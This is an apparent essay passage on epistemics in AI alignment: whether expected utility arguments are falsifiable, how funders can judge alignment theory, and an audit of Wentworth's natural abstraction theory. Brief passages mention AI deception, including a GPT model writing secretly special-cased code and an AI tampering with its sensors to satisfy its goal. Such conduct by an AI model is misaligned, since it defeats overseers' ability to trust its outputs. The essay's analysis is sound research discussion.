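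Researchers have proposed several explanations for the remaining waste. The cycle produces heat, which some animals may use. It can also make a cell's chemistry more responsive. If the forward reaction runs at 100 units and the reverse at 90, the net flow is 10. Raising the forward rate by 10 percent, to 110, doubles the net flow to 20. Without the reverse reaction, the same change would raise it by only 10 percent. In *Controlled burn*, a review of energy-wasting reactions in bacteria, Jakowec and Finkel explain that biologists have considered these reactions a result of poor regulation or a way to get rid of excess energy. They think mounting evidence instead connects the reactions with how bacteria sense their condition and adapt to stress, such as when nutrients run short.

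The prediction is false as a universal rule, but Wentworth expected occasional exceptions, and many in a cell's signaling networks, where cells burn energy to respond quickly or keep a concentration steady. He expected this to be mostly not an issue in metabolism, though, and the textbook cycle is part of metabolism, so it counts somewhat against him. How much depends on how common such cycles are and how much energy they use.

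His fallback prediction was that if a cell breaks the rule, biologists who investigate will probably find that it is spending the energy on something useful they hadn't understood. If they don't, he wrote, that is "a very big strike" against expected utility theory. The history Jakowec and Finkel describe fits the fallback fairly well, since biologists who looked again at apparent waste found signs of a purpose.

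However, a biologist with enough imagination can suggest a purpose for almost anything. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that when one story about what a trait is for fails, their colleagues tend to invent another. To make the fallback a strict test, researchers would have to name the purpose before running the experiment. They could alter a bacterium so that the two reactions never run together, and predict in which conditions the altered strain will grow more slowly. If it grew as well as the original in every condition the species normally meets, the theory would have failed.

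Even if the prediction about bacteria proved correct, it would give only limited support to Yudkowsky's argument about AI. Any biologist who thinks evolution selects against waste would make roughly the same prediction without mentioning utility. Wentworth also distinguished consistent values from consequentialism. A system can behave as though it had consistent values without planning anything, and one with plenty of resources can pursue a goal wastefully. The efficiency of bacteria is therefore little evidence about whether a trained AI will pursue long-term goals.

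### What could refute the theory

Shimi liked the example but objected more generally that neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky had given a way to show the theory wrong. Wentworth had at first written only that if the prediction failed, we would probably have discovered something interesting about the cell. This sounded to Shimi as though no result could count against the theory. Wentworth answered that this claim about the cell was itself falsifiable, and added the sentence about a big strike to make that clear. Shimi thought this was a great way of framing it.

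Another commenter defended Wentworth with a comparison to thermodynamics, which limits how much of the heat supplied to an engine can become work. An ideal *Carnot engine* running between 500 and 300 kelvins converts 1 − 300/500, or 40 percent. If an inventor showed him an engine that seemed to convert 50 percent, the commenter would assume that it had a hidden source of energy, not that thermodynamics was wrong. Enough such engines, or a better theory that explained both the old and new observations, could change his mind.

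A sensible physicist would react this way because thermodynamics has given exact and correct answers about engines, chemical reactions and much else for well over a century. Expected utility theory has no comparable record with AI systems, and Ngo had asked whether it deserves the same trust. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it did. He said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would simply tell people they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate.

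In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, described what the commenter was doing. Scientists seldom test a theory alone. They protect a *hard core* of central principles with a *protective belt* of further assumptions, and when a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. Lakatos considered this legitimate, and necessary for any young theory. He called a research program *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away failures afterwards.

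Defenses of Newton's theory of gravity have both succeeded and failed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it wasn't there, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. In both cases Le Verrier predicted where astronomers would find a planet, so observations could refute his defense of Newton.

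Wentworth's fallback is a move of this kind. He keeps the core idea that organisms use resources efficiently, attributes an exception to a purpose nobody has noticed, and says that people should be able to find that purpose. Yudkowsky handled an exception differently in his conversation with Ngo. Ngo mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that this showed people understand their own consequentialism poorly, not that they depart from it. He may be right, but he didn't say what anyone should expect to observe if he is.

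### Which version of the charge survives

No experiment could refute expected utility theory as mathematics, and this is not a flaw in the theory. Similarly, if you mix a liter of water with a liter of alcohol, you get slightly less than two liters. This shows that adding the volumes was the wrong way to describe the mixture, but it doesn't refute 1 + 1 = 2. Shimi made a similar point that addition can be true and still be the wrong tool for a problem.

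The claim that capable AI systems will behave roughly as the mathematics describes is falsifiable. Researchers could train systems that solve many novel problems and find that their choices don't fit any stable set of values and probabilities, even when they lose a great deal by being inconsistent. That result would count against Yudkowsky's advance prediction, so the strongest form of the charge, that nothing could ever count against his view, is wrong.

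In 2021 neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth could point to a confirmed prediction that favored the theory over its serious rivals as a guide to advanced AI. They also hadn't said how many exceptions, or what kind, would make them give it up. In Lakatos's terms, the program had a core and a belt of adjustable assumptions, but it had not yet had a success like the prediction of Neptune. This isn't evidence that the theory is false, but someone who lacked Yudkowsky's intuitions had no good reason to be as confident in it as he was.

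Shimi had the impression that Yudkowsky and Wentworth could often tell at a glance that a proposal for aligning AI would fail. It would have helped if they had stated their reasons as explicit barriers, as Shimi suggested. Other people could then have looked for a proposal that gets past one, and a success would have shown exactly what was wrong with their reasoning. Computer scientists have barriers of this kind for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They haven't answered it, but they have proved that several families of arguments can't settle it, so they can dismiss many attempted proofs quickly. Shimi accepted that finding such barriers for alignment might be very hard.

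### The word "unfalsifiable" in 2025

In 2025 the same word became prominent in an argument about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacked the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. They wrote for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. Barnett had earlier objected that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything new about the period before the catastrophe. This is close to what Ngo asked for, but it concerns a forecast about what AI will do to humanity rather than a claim that researchers have made progress outsiders can't see. People could refute the forecast by building the AI systems the book warns about and living with them safely, but they couldn't confirm it, because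 it predicts that everyone would die.

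## The claim that funders cannot tell real theory from imitation, 2020 to 2026

Ngo knew Yudkowsky's writings well but couldn't work out for himself what followed from the theory behind them. A donor without technical training is in a worse position, because he has to decide whom to pay. John Wentworth, who gave Ngo the prediction about bacteria, had argued in 2020 that money can't buy expertise for someone who can't recognize it. In 2022 Yudkowsky made a similar argument about alignment research and added that funders couldn't tell good work from bad without his help.

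### Expertise that money cannot buy

Wentworth's essay "What Money Cannot Buy" uses the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and sons by infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. The king could easily have afforded the farmer's knowledge, but many healers claimed to know how to prevent smallpox, and he had no way to tell which was right.

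Wentworth's sequel, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), has modern examples. Somebody probably knows which orders a US president could give to raise GDP efficiently, but the president can't tell that person from the millions who only claim to know. Jeff Bezos can't buy a cure for cancer for the same reason, even if someone knows how to develop one within five years for a billion dollars. Wentworth notes that people who are wrong may believe their own claims, so a buyer can't solve the problem by learning to spot liars.

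The number of false claimants matters as much as the buyer's ignorance. Suppose one claimant in 100 is a real expert, and the buyer has a test that real experts pass five times as often as the others do. Someone who passes then has about a 5 percent chance of being a real expert (odds of 5:99). If the buyer divides his money equally among those who pass, about 95 percent of it goes to people who can't help him. If the tests are independent, a second equally good test would raise the experts' share to about 20 percent, and a third to about 56 percent. A buyer without expertise can therefore still improve his chances of funding real experts, but he needs several separate kinds of evidence.

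A funder can also pay for a test of the idea instead of judging the person. In 1796 Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed healthy. Louis XV could have ordered such a trial without understanding why cowpox worked. Bezos could offer a prize for a cancer cure and pay once patients recovered. Wentworth concludes only that money can't buy expertise when non-experts can't distinguish it from noise. His conclusion applies best to fields where nobody can run a decisive test soon, and Yudkowsky thinks alignment is one of them.

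### Yudkowsky's version of the argument

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and had no "recognition function" for noticing progress if it occurred. He thought almost everyone in the field worked on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. He expected another billion dollars to produce mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere.

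Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment. He argued that their achievements are easy to recognize because people in their fields quickly learn which results are good, and that they may do worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would notice their talent, which may not be where humanity most needed it. And the ability he was looking for is rare, so most of them probably lack it.

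Together, Wentworth and Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Few people can do real work on alignment theory, and many more think they can.
2. A funder who can't do the work can't tell these groups apart.
3. Credentials help little, because people earn the most reliable ones in fields with quick feedback.
4. Producing a paper that looks like progress is easier than making progress, and it can win the same grant.
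5. More money will therefore mostly buy work that looks like progress.

The claim that funders cannot tell real theory from imitation is too strong. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review showed that outsiders can tell good mathematics from bad but have much more trouble judging whether a theorem will help make AI safe. This supports the narrower conclusion that funders can identify sound theory but can't be confident that it is relevant to AI safety.

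Yudkowsky's third premise also allows some exceptions. He conceded that talented people who are still young, interested and well read are more likely to contribute than a random person. Credentials are therefore weak evidence, which a funder can still combine with other evidence.

As a partial remedy, Yudkowsky suggested that funders credibly promise to pay large sums for good work after someone has produced it, and keep this separate from grants to people who might produce it later. A funder who pays afterwards doesn't have to predict who will succeed, and can wait for other people to use the work or find mistakes in it. But the funder still has to recognize good work, and a prize committee drawn from the field can't help with that if the field can't recognize good work either.

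### Whether a few people can tell

Even if funders can't recognize experts on alignment, it doesn't follow that Yudkowsky or anyone else has the judgment they lack. Such a claim would be harder for funders to accept, because they couldn't recognize Yudkowsky as an expert either. To trust him, they would need some other evidence that he can tell good research from bad.

Yudkowsky's test of who counted as his peer was whether they could write his list from scratch without prompting. Reading the list and agreeing with it, he wrote, would not make anyone a core alignment researcher. Nobody else had written such a list, and he took this as a sign that humanity had only one person who could, though he allowed that someone might have had the knowledge and been unable to write it up. Nobody who has read the published list can now pass the test. He also said that the ability to notice deadly difficulties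 unprompted was an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" to him, which he did not know how to train into others. Funders would have difficulty looking for this ability if he could not describe it himself.

His record is mixed evidence, because he recognized the danger of advanced AI early but was wrong about how promising MIRI's unpublished research program was.

An edited version of the essay, which MIRI last updated in May 2025, keeps Yudkowsky's remarks about the recognition function and the billion dollars. It omits his remarks about legible geniuses, about funders who need his help, and about who counts as his peer. The edited version labels this part as abridged, so Yudkowsky may still believe what he left out. But it makes the general complaint about the field without claiming that he is the one to judge it.

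Rob Bensinger of MIRI was more modest about its judgment in a 2022 online discussion, writing that MIRI did not know in advance which research directions would succeed. It therefore wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever had worked best. Bensinger still thought that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on optimistic assumptions that would make their research useless if the problem was as hard as MIRI expected. He was speaking for himself, since Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed his comments.

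On this view, insiders can rule out hopeless approaches but can't tell which of the others will succeed. This is easier to believe and to check, because a critic who rejects an approach can say which step will fail. However, the plan depends on people recognizing which approach has produced results, and Yudkowsky said the field could not do this.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano had been the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisors about MIRI's work in 2016. He answered Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted part of the complaint, writing that many alignment projects fail to address the key difficulties because people gravitate to whatever is tractable. He also thought that companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events would not force people to answer some of the most important questions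 in time. Answering them would therefore depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

But Christiano denied that Yudkowsky had any special expertise in how research makes progress. He thought Yudkowsky's claims about it were not grounded in the history of science, familiarity with working academic fields or research experience. Christiano could recall two relevant predictions by Yudkowsky, and both were wrong. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012, and had expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Two predictions are a small sample, but they concern the judgment Yudkowsky was asking funders to rely on.

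Christiano also questioned how Yudkowsky dismissed research. He argued that the failure of one version of a technique doesn't show that the technique is hopeless, because later researchers can choose a different version. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction from people. Christiano considered this little evidence that corrigibility was unworkable, since MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thought a critic rejecting a whole line of research has to address its strongest version and explain why no later version could get around the objection.

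He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about checking work, writing that in almost any field it is much easier to verify a solution than to produce one. He was discussing research proposed by AI systems, but if the same is true of human research, funders can judge work they couldn't do themselves. The 2016 review supports this for checking proofs, but not for judging relevance.

Christiano answered the claim that nobody else could have written the list by saying that other people had different priorities. He thought *AGI Ruin* mostly collected earlier points, and that other researchers were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties. His example was a report by the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. By his count, it described at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's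 list, and about half of those ten were also in the list. One is that an AI can satisfy a goal about what its sensors show by tampering with the sensors. Readers can check his comparison against the two documents, but he was defending his own organization's work and had discussed these subjects with Yudkowsky before.

Christiano then asked for evidence that Yudkowsky's intuitions worked. He argued that if the previous twenty years had supported them, Yudkowsky should be able to predict the future better than people who didn't share them. If he couldn't, people should be very skeptical that the evidence had supported his intuitions much. Christiano offered to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky liked. Ngo had asked for past successes, whereas outsiders could score Christiano's contest without understanding either man's theory.

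Christiano allowed that mathematicians can also develop a reliable sense of which theorems are true without experiments, by proving many similar ones. But when two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it with a proof, not by comparing how strongly each feels. He thought Yudkowsky should likewise write out his arguments so that others could examine them. In his opinion, anyone who pressed on the key points would quickly reach details that Yudkowsky could not easily defend to a smart, disinterested audience.

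When *AGI Ruin* appeared, one commenter privately listed disagreements with it, and later found that many matched Christiano's. For example, both thought Yudkowsky tended to treat approaches that might not work as doomed. By Goldman's standard, this agreement counts for more than that of readers whom Christiano persuaded, because the commenter reached the objections independently. The commenter also called it insane to think that people are unlikely to contribute to alignment unless they discovered the problem themselves, and pointed out that nobody requires this of people who work on climate change.

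Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept the list private. He wondered whether people had been reluctant to disagree with him in public until Christiano did, and suspected that his own pessimism had earlier helped other pessimists speak up. If he was right, funders can't learn much from how many people publicly take each side, because many may be waiting for a prominent person to go first.

Christiano's reply shows funders that two experienced insiders disagree about what good research looks like. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for a LessWrong review of the best posts of 2022, places Christiano in a camp it calls "Prosers" and Yudkowsky in one it calls "Poets". A funder who chooses advisors from only one camp has largely decided what kind of research to support.

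### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, who had praised logical induction in 2016, suggested a standard that funders can apply without choosing a camp. He wrote *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, partway through a year at OpenAI. Borrowing terms from Judaism, he called Yudkowsky and MIRI the "Orthodox" branch of the field and placed himself in a "Reform" branch. He wrote that the Orthodox had limited interest in research on existing AI systems, while Reform researchers saw it as one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas were promising. Reform researchers also wanted mainstream scientists to take part.

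Aaronson's reasoning, as he explained in an interview with Filan (2023), was that a science needs a clear mathematical theory or experimental data to make progress, because researchers need "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong." For most of its history, his own field of quantum computing had a precise theory but almost no experiments on an interesting scale. Deep learning had enormous amounts of data but very little theory that explained its success. Aaronson thought that alignment had lacked both for decades, and that scientific progress is almost impossible without either. His slides for a May 2023 talk, also titled *Reform AI Alignment*, give a milder version in which scientists "generally want" at least one of the two.

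Aaronson compared alignment to string theory, which tries to unify physics without directly relevant experiments or a clear definition of the whole theory. Filan objected that parts of string theory are clear enough to fill a mathematics textbook. Aaronson agreed that string theorists had achieved a surprising amount, partly by isolating parts they could study precisely, and recommended that alignment researchers do the same.

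MIRI could answer that logical induction passes Aaronson's test, since it has exact definitions and its theorems can be proved or refuted. The test helps a funder avoid theory that nobody can check, but theory can pass it and still be irrelevant.

The same is true of his example from computer science. Asked whether anyone has made progress on P versus NP, he answers that people have solved many problems that, as far as he can tell, lie on any path to a solution, but that nobody knows how long the path is. In alignment, experts such as Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree even about which problems are on the path.

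Aaronson had also formed an outsider's opinion of MIRI over many years. Its work looked to him like philosophy from first principles, close to theology, though he said he meant no insult. He told Filan that he would have felt bad saying, as an outsider, that he saw no clear progress, but many leaders of the field were saying so themselves. When insiders and outsiders agree that a field has made little progress, inferential distance isn't needed to explain why the outsiders are unimpressed. However, Yudkowsky meant that nobody had come close to solving the problem, and a field can be far from its goal and still learn things that outsiders miss.

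Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised the main objection under Aaronson's post. He asked how studying the failures of an image generator like DALL-E would reveal which methods could align an AI that acts on its own and may deceive people. He agreed that people are terrible at solving problems without feedback, but considered this a reason for pessimism. Researchers who study the wrong kind of system can discover their mistakes about it and still be wrong about the kind they fear.

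Aaronson's answer depends on how AI develops. He expected machines to learn deceit gradually, so that researchers could study clumsy attempts before skillful ones. In one example, someone asked a GPT model for a sorting program that would secretly treat the number five differently, and the model wrote one with a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. If AI instead jumped from harmless to secretly plotting against humanity, Aaronson said, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that people were doomed.

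His rule is still useful to a funder who can't settle that question. Anyone can ask researchers what would show they were wrong, and when they expect to find out. But a funder who insists on a quick answer may select the tractable problems that both Yudkowsky and Christiano think already attract too many people.

### Trusted individuals at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who discussed MIRI with Karnofsky in 2011, on which grants to make. It asks people Tallinn trusts how they would spend his money, rather than having the same panel of referees review every project.

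The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve of these judges, called Recommenders. Six sat on a Main Track, and three each on tracks concerned with fairness and freedom. Each Recommender estimated how much good every additional dollar given to each applicant would do, and revised the estimates after talking with the others. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of deferring to each Recommender. Software then combined both sets of estimates, and Tallinn could make some final adjustments. The fund recommended $34.33 million in all.

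This process lets Tallinn specify precisely how much he trusts each Recommender, but he still has to decide how much trust each one deserves, which is the problem Wentworth's buyer faces. He can, however, observe the same Recommenders over several rounds and adjust their weights.

Wentworth was himself among the grantees. The fund also recommended money for Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, and for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Vanessa Kosoy continues her research on idealized agents. The "average" column comes from a simulated Recommender whose opinions are the average of all twelve Recommenders' opinions.

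| Theoretical research | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Eisenstat | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |

These three grants add up to $991,000, or just under 3 percent of the total. Recommenders on two separate tracks supported each of them. At least one recommender publicly disowned two other grants, but none disowned these three. The announcement lists amounts and purposes but not reasons, so a reader can't tell whether anyone checked the theory or just trusted the person who wrote it.

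Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, leaders of MIRI, were Recommenders on the Main Track. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, but all but $46,000 came from the Freedom Track, where neither man was a Recommender. Most of the money was conditional on MIRI raising an equal amount elsewhere. By then MIRI was prioritizing policy and public communication, so the grant was not mainly a judgment of its mathematics.

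The fund says its process generally favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. This helps unusual research. Suppose a valuable project has a 20 percent chance of exciting any given Recommender and a worthless one has a 5 percent chance. If twelve Recommenders judge independently, the valuable project will excite at least one of them 93 percent of the time, but a majority less than 1 percent of the time. The worthless project will also excite at least one Recommender 46 percent of the time, so the valuable project is only about twice as likely to find a supporter.

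In its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. The fund works with its funders to list possible Recommenders, then invites people from that list. Applicants normally need a small early grant from a "Speculator", one of the "trusted individuals" chosen by Tallinn or an advisor to the fund. Speculators consider the fund's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasons for thinking an application strong. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has received such a grant, but they don't have to evaluate each one fully.

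Skimming may be enough to judge a familiar kind of project, but it isn't much help in judging a theory like MIRI's, whose value Dewey still didn't see after about 100 hours of study. A Recommender with little time will have to rely on what he already knows about the applicant, which favors theorists with friends or readers among the Recommenders.

### Fund managers, program staff and outside experts

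The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, has also relied on a small group. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' report, *July 2021*, lists $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients, an average of about $54,600. Evan Hubinger, one of the report's five authors, was then a researcher at MIRI. Many of the fund's public grant explanations were very detailed, so outsiders could examine its reasoning as well as its choices. But the fund had recently made these public reports optional for grantees.

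It had also received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Support from two funds for the same theorist is therefore not necessarily independent endorsement, since the funds may share money, advisors and acquaintances.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving later that year) told applicants more about what it wanted. It published a call for technical safety research that listed 21 areas, and it expected to spend about $40 million. Two of the areas, listed under "trust from first principles", were largely theoretical. One was the study of which solutions training tends to favor, and the other was using a network's internal workings to estimate how often it will misbehave. Both concern neural networks, so they are closer to existing AI than most of the work Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. Publishing such a list lets others criticize a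 funder's view of what is relevant before it makes any grants.

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. It looked further outside the field, inviting proposals from specialists in subjects such as computational complexity, cryptography and game theory, where researchers already agree on what counts as a proof. The project's advisory board included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

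An expert like Goldwasser can recognize a deep result in her field even if nobody in AI safety has heard of its author, and she has less reason than an insider to hope that alignment theory succeeds. But Yudkowsky would call her a legible genius from a field with good feedback, and it is unclear how much her experience would help her judge which theorems will matter for alignment. Trusted individuals who know alignment theory may judge that better, but they are also more likely to share the field's mistakes, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

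A funder can ask insiders to write down why a theory would help and which results it needs, then ask outside experts whether those results are true, new and sufficient for the stated purpose. Open Philanthropy did something close to this in 2016 when it gave its reviewers and advisors different questions. The outside experts would need more time than they had then, and their reasons would have to be public for other donors to learn from them.

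## An outside audit of the natural abstraction theory, 2023 to 2026

John Wentworth's theory of *natural abstractions* has had a long public examination that no funder ordered. In March 2023, three researchers published an audit of his work on it, with proofs and reasons that any donor could read. Wentworth had argued in 2020 that people can't buy expertise if they can't recognize it, and his own supporters faced that problem.

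### The hypothesis

An abstraction keeps a little information about a complicated thing and throws away the rest. Engineers describe a computer chip by the voltages at various points and ignore the individual electrons. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most minds, human or artificial, will settle on roughly the same abstractions, because the world makes some summaries far more useful than others. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but can ignore the motion of each hair, which has no predictable effect on the mouse.

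If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, researchers can expect to find human concepts inside advanced AI systems, and perhaps direct a system toward the ones people care about. Otherwise, such a system may think in terms nobody can translate. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. A baby must have narrowed down what a word could mean before hearing it, which suggests that human minds, at least, divide up the world in similar ways.

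### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that helps explain observations but is not itself directly observed. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call a latent *natural* for two parts of a system if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that once you know the latent, learning about one part gives you no more information about the other. *Redundancy* means that you can work out the latent from either part alone.

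Suppose you draw a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent, and you flip it in two runs of 1,000. If you don't know which kind of coin it is, the first run helps you predict the second, since 600 heads in one means you should expect about 600 in the other. Once you know the kind, the first run is no further help, so the kind is a mediator. The kind is also redundant for all practical purposes, because you can identify it from either run alone. A 60 percent coin has less than one chance in a billion of landing heads 500 times or fewer in a run.

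Most other quantities fail one of the conditions. The exact number of heads in the first run is also a mediator, but you can't work it out from the second run. You can tell from either run that someone flipped a coin, but knowing this doesn't make the runs independent.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant quantity. Call the two parts X and Y, the mediator M and the redundant quantity R. Because R is redundant, there are functions f and g such that R = f(X) and also R = g(Y). Now suppose you learn that M has the value *m*. X and Y are then independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are independent too. But both of them are R, so R is independent of itself. For any value *r*,

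P(R = *r* given *m*) = P(f(X) = *r* and g(Y) = *r* given *m*)

= P(f(X) = *r* given *m*) × P(g(Y) = *r* given *m*)

= P(R = *r* given *m*)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. So once you know *m*, every value of R is either certain or impossible, which means M determines R.

This gives a guarantee of translation. Suppose Alice thinks about the coin in terms of its kind, and Bob uses another latent, such as the setting of the machine that made it. If Bob's latent fully explains the connection between the two runs, it is a mediator, and Alice's latent can be calculated from it. If both latents are natural, each can be calculated from the other. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose the whole first run or the whole second run as his mediator, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to be calculable from his only if it can be calculated from each run.

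The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. In their example, the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and R is whether most flips in the first run were heads. Someone who sees only the second run has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most twice that, about 0.12 bits, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

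Anyone who knows some probability theory can check the exact proof in a few minutes, so its correctness is not in doubt. The theorem's significance is also fairly easy to see, since it states exactly when one observer can guarantee that another shares a concept. But it assumes that the two observers agree on how to divide the system into two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each have a latent that fully explains the connection between them. Many systems have no natural latent, and where one exists, Wentworth and Lorell give only intuitive reasons to expect that real minds will use it.

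### What the auditors checked

In early 2023, Wentworth's theory was still spread over many posts that built on one another, and most of its definitions and proofs were informal. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan tried to separate what he had proved from what he had conjectured. They worked on AI safety, so they were outsiders to the theory but not to the field. They met Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him, and showed him a draft.

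The audit began by splitting the hypothesis into nine claims, some of which its supporters seldom stated. One is that the abstractions minds use are roughly discrete. A gear has a speed of rotation and a temperature, and you can estimate both from any small patch of it. You can also estimate any of the infinitely many weighted mixtures of the two. The theory requires minds to prefer speed and temperature to these mixtures, but none of the mathematics implied that they would.

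The auditors then wrote full proofs of two theorems for which Wentworth had given detailed sketches. One of them, the *Telephone theorem*, concerns information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. It states that the information each link carries about the start of the chain stops changing far enough along. Wentworth had used the theorem to argue that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the original system, and had called this claim "basically proven." Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the theorem puts no limit on the summary's size. For example, if every player in the game repeats a thousand-page book perfectly, the theorem holds, but the summary is the whole book.

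The other theorem generalizes a classical result in statistics, and the auditors proved it except for some technical conditions that still needed clarifying. Wentworth had hoped to connect it to abstractions through a further result, for which he had mentioned a proof in 2022. He told the auditors that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the result had an 80 percent chance of being false. The remaining claims, about redundant information, had only rough sketches or intuitive arguments behind them.

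In these cases the auditors learned of the mistake from Wentworth, when they asked him how the pieces of the theory fit together. Until someone asked and published his answers, a reader of his posts could easily have had more confidence in the theory than he did.

Some of the auditors' objections would have applied even if every proof had been complete. One was that the definitions depend on how you describe a system. For example, two particles might be either both near +1 on a line or both near −1. You can work out which side they are on from the position of either particle, so that information is redundant. If you instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, you can work out the side only from the midpoint. The information is no longer redundant, although nothing physical has changed.

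The theory also ignored how minds store information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled this way contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Similarly, two minds could hold the same information about a concept and never manage to translate between their versions. Finally, many of the theorems held only at infinite distance, whereas people use most concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy.

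These objections are about significance, and checking proofs alone would not have produced them. Raising them required knowledge of information theory and machine learning, and enough time with Wentworth's posts to understand what he wanted the definitions to do.

### Missing experiments

Wentworth described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and he had developed much of the theory to test it. In three posts in 2021, he sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, the auditors found no major tests and called their absence worrying.

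An appendix to the audit, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, quotes John Wentworth's 2022 report on two smaller experiments he hadn't written up. An attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world on a grid, "basically did not work." Another, with a neural network that generates images, "worked quite well." Readers could not tell how he had defined success in either case, so they had little reason to change their minds.

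The auditors suggested a test using a standard collection of handwritten digits. Researchers would train a program to find the smallest summary of each image that makes its pixels independent of one another. If the theory is right, the summary should record which digit the image shows and something about the handwriting. If the summary looked like nonsense, either the theory could be wrong or the program could have stored sensible information in an unreadable form. The auditors knew of this and other problems with the design, and offered it only as a starting point.

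The auditors agreed that a good theory of abstraction could help with AI safety in several ways, but they were less convinced that this theory was the best approach. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks were already learning whether different networks form the same concepts, and had started without Wentworth's mathematics.

### Wentworth's response

Wentworth accepted much of this in the comments. He agreed with the points about infinite limits and how minds store information, and said he had been working on both. He also agreed that he had been overexcited when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven.

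He did not accept the objection about the two particles. Physical influences are local, so he thought the world has a preferred division into small patches of space and time, and that descriptions mixing distant patches are artificial. Jenner doubted this, since physicists often describe many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it.

Wentworth also defended his informal style. He thought that academic researchers add formal detail to make their work easy to defend, even when the details don't match reality. He expected to find the right theory faster by waiting to add formal details until he knew which ones were right. He ran experiments to learn for himself, not to convince others. This may be an efficient way to work, but it gives outsiders little evidence for judging his progress in the meantime.

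He answered the doubts about relevance differently. He didn't think it should yet be clear to outsiders that agent foundations needs a theory of abstraction. He wrote that people would see the need only after spending a lot of time trying and failing to solve the field's problems and running into the same obstacle. This is the usual appeal to inferential distance, and he made it about the one question for which neither side could offer a proof or an experiment.

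The auditors' judgment of how much work remained soon looked better than Wentworth's. His posts had suggested that much of the theory was finished. Jenner, who had not spent years on the theory, expected that most of the work still lay in turning the ideas into useful statements about finite systems. Wentworth replied that the finite case had been harder than he expected, and that Jenner's instincts might be better than his own.

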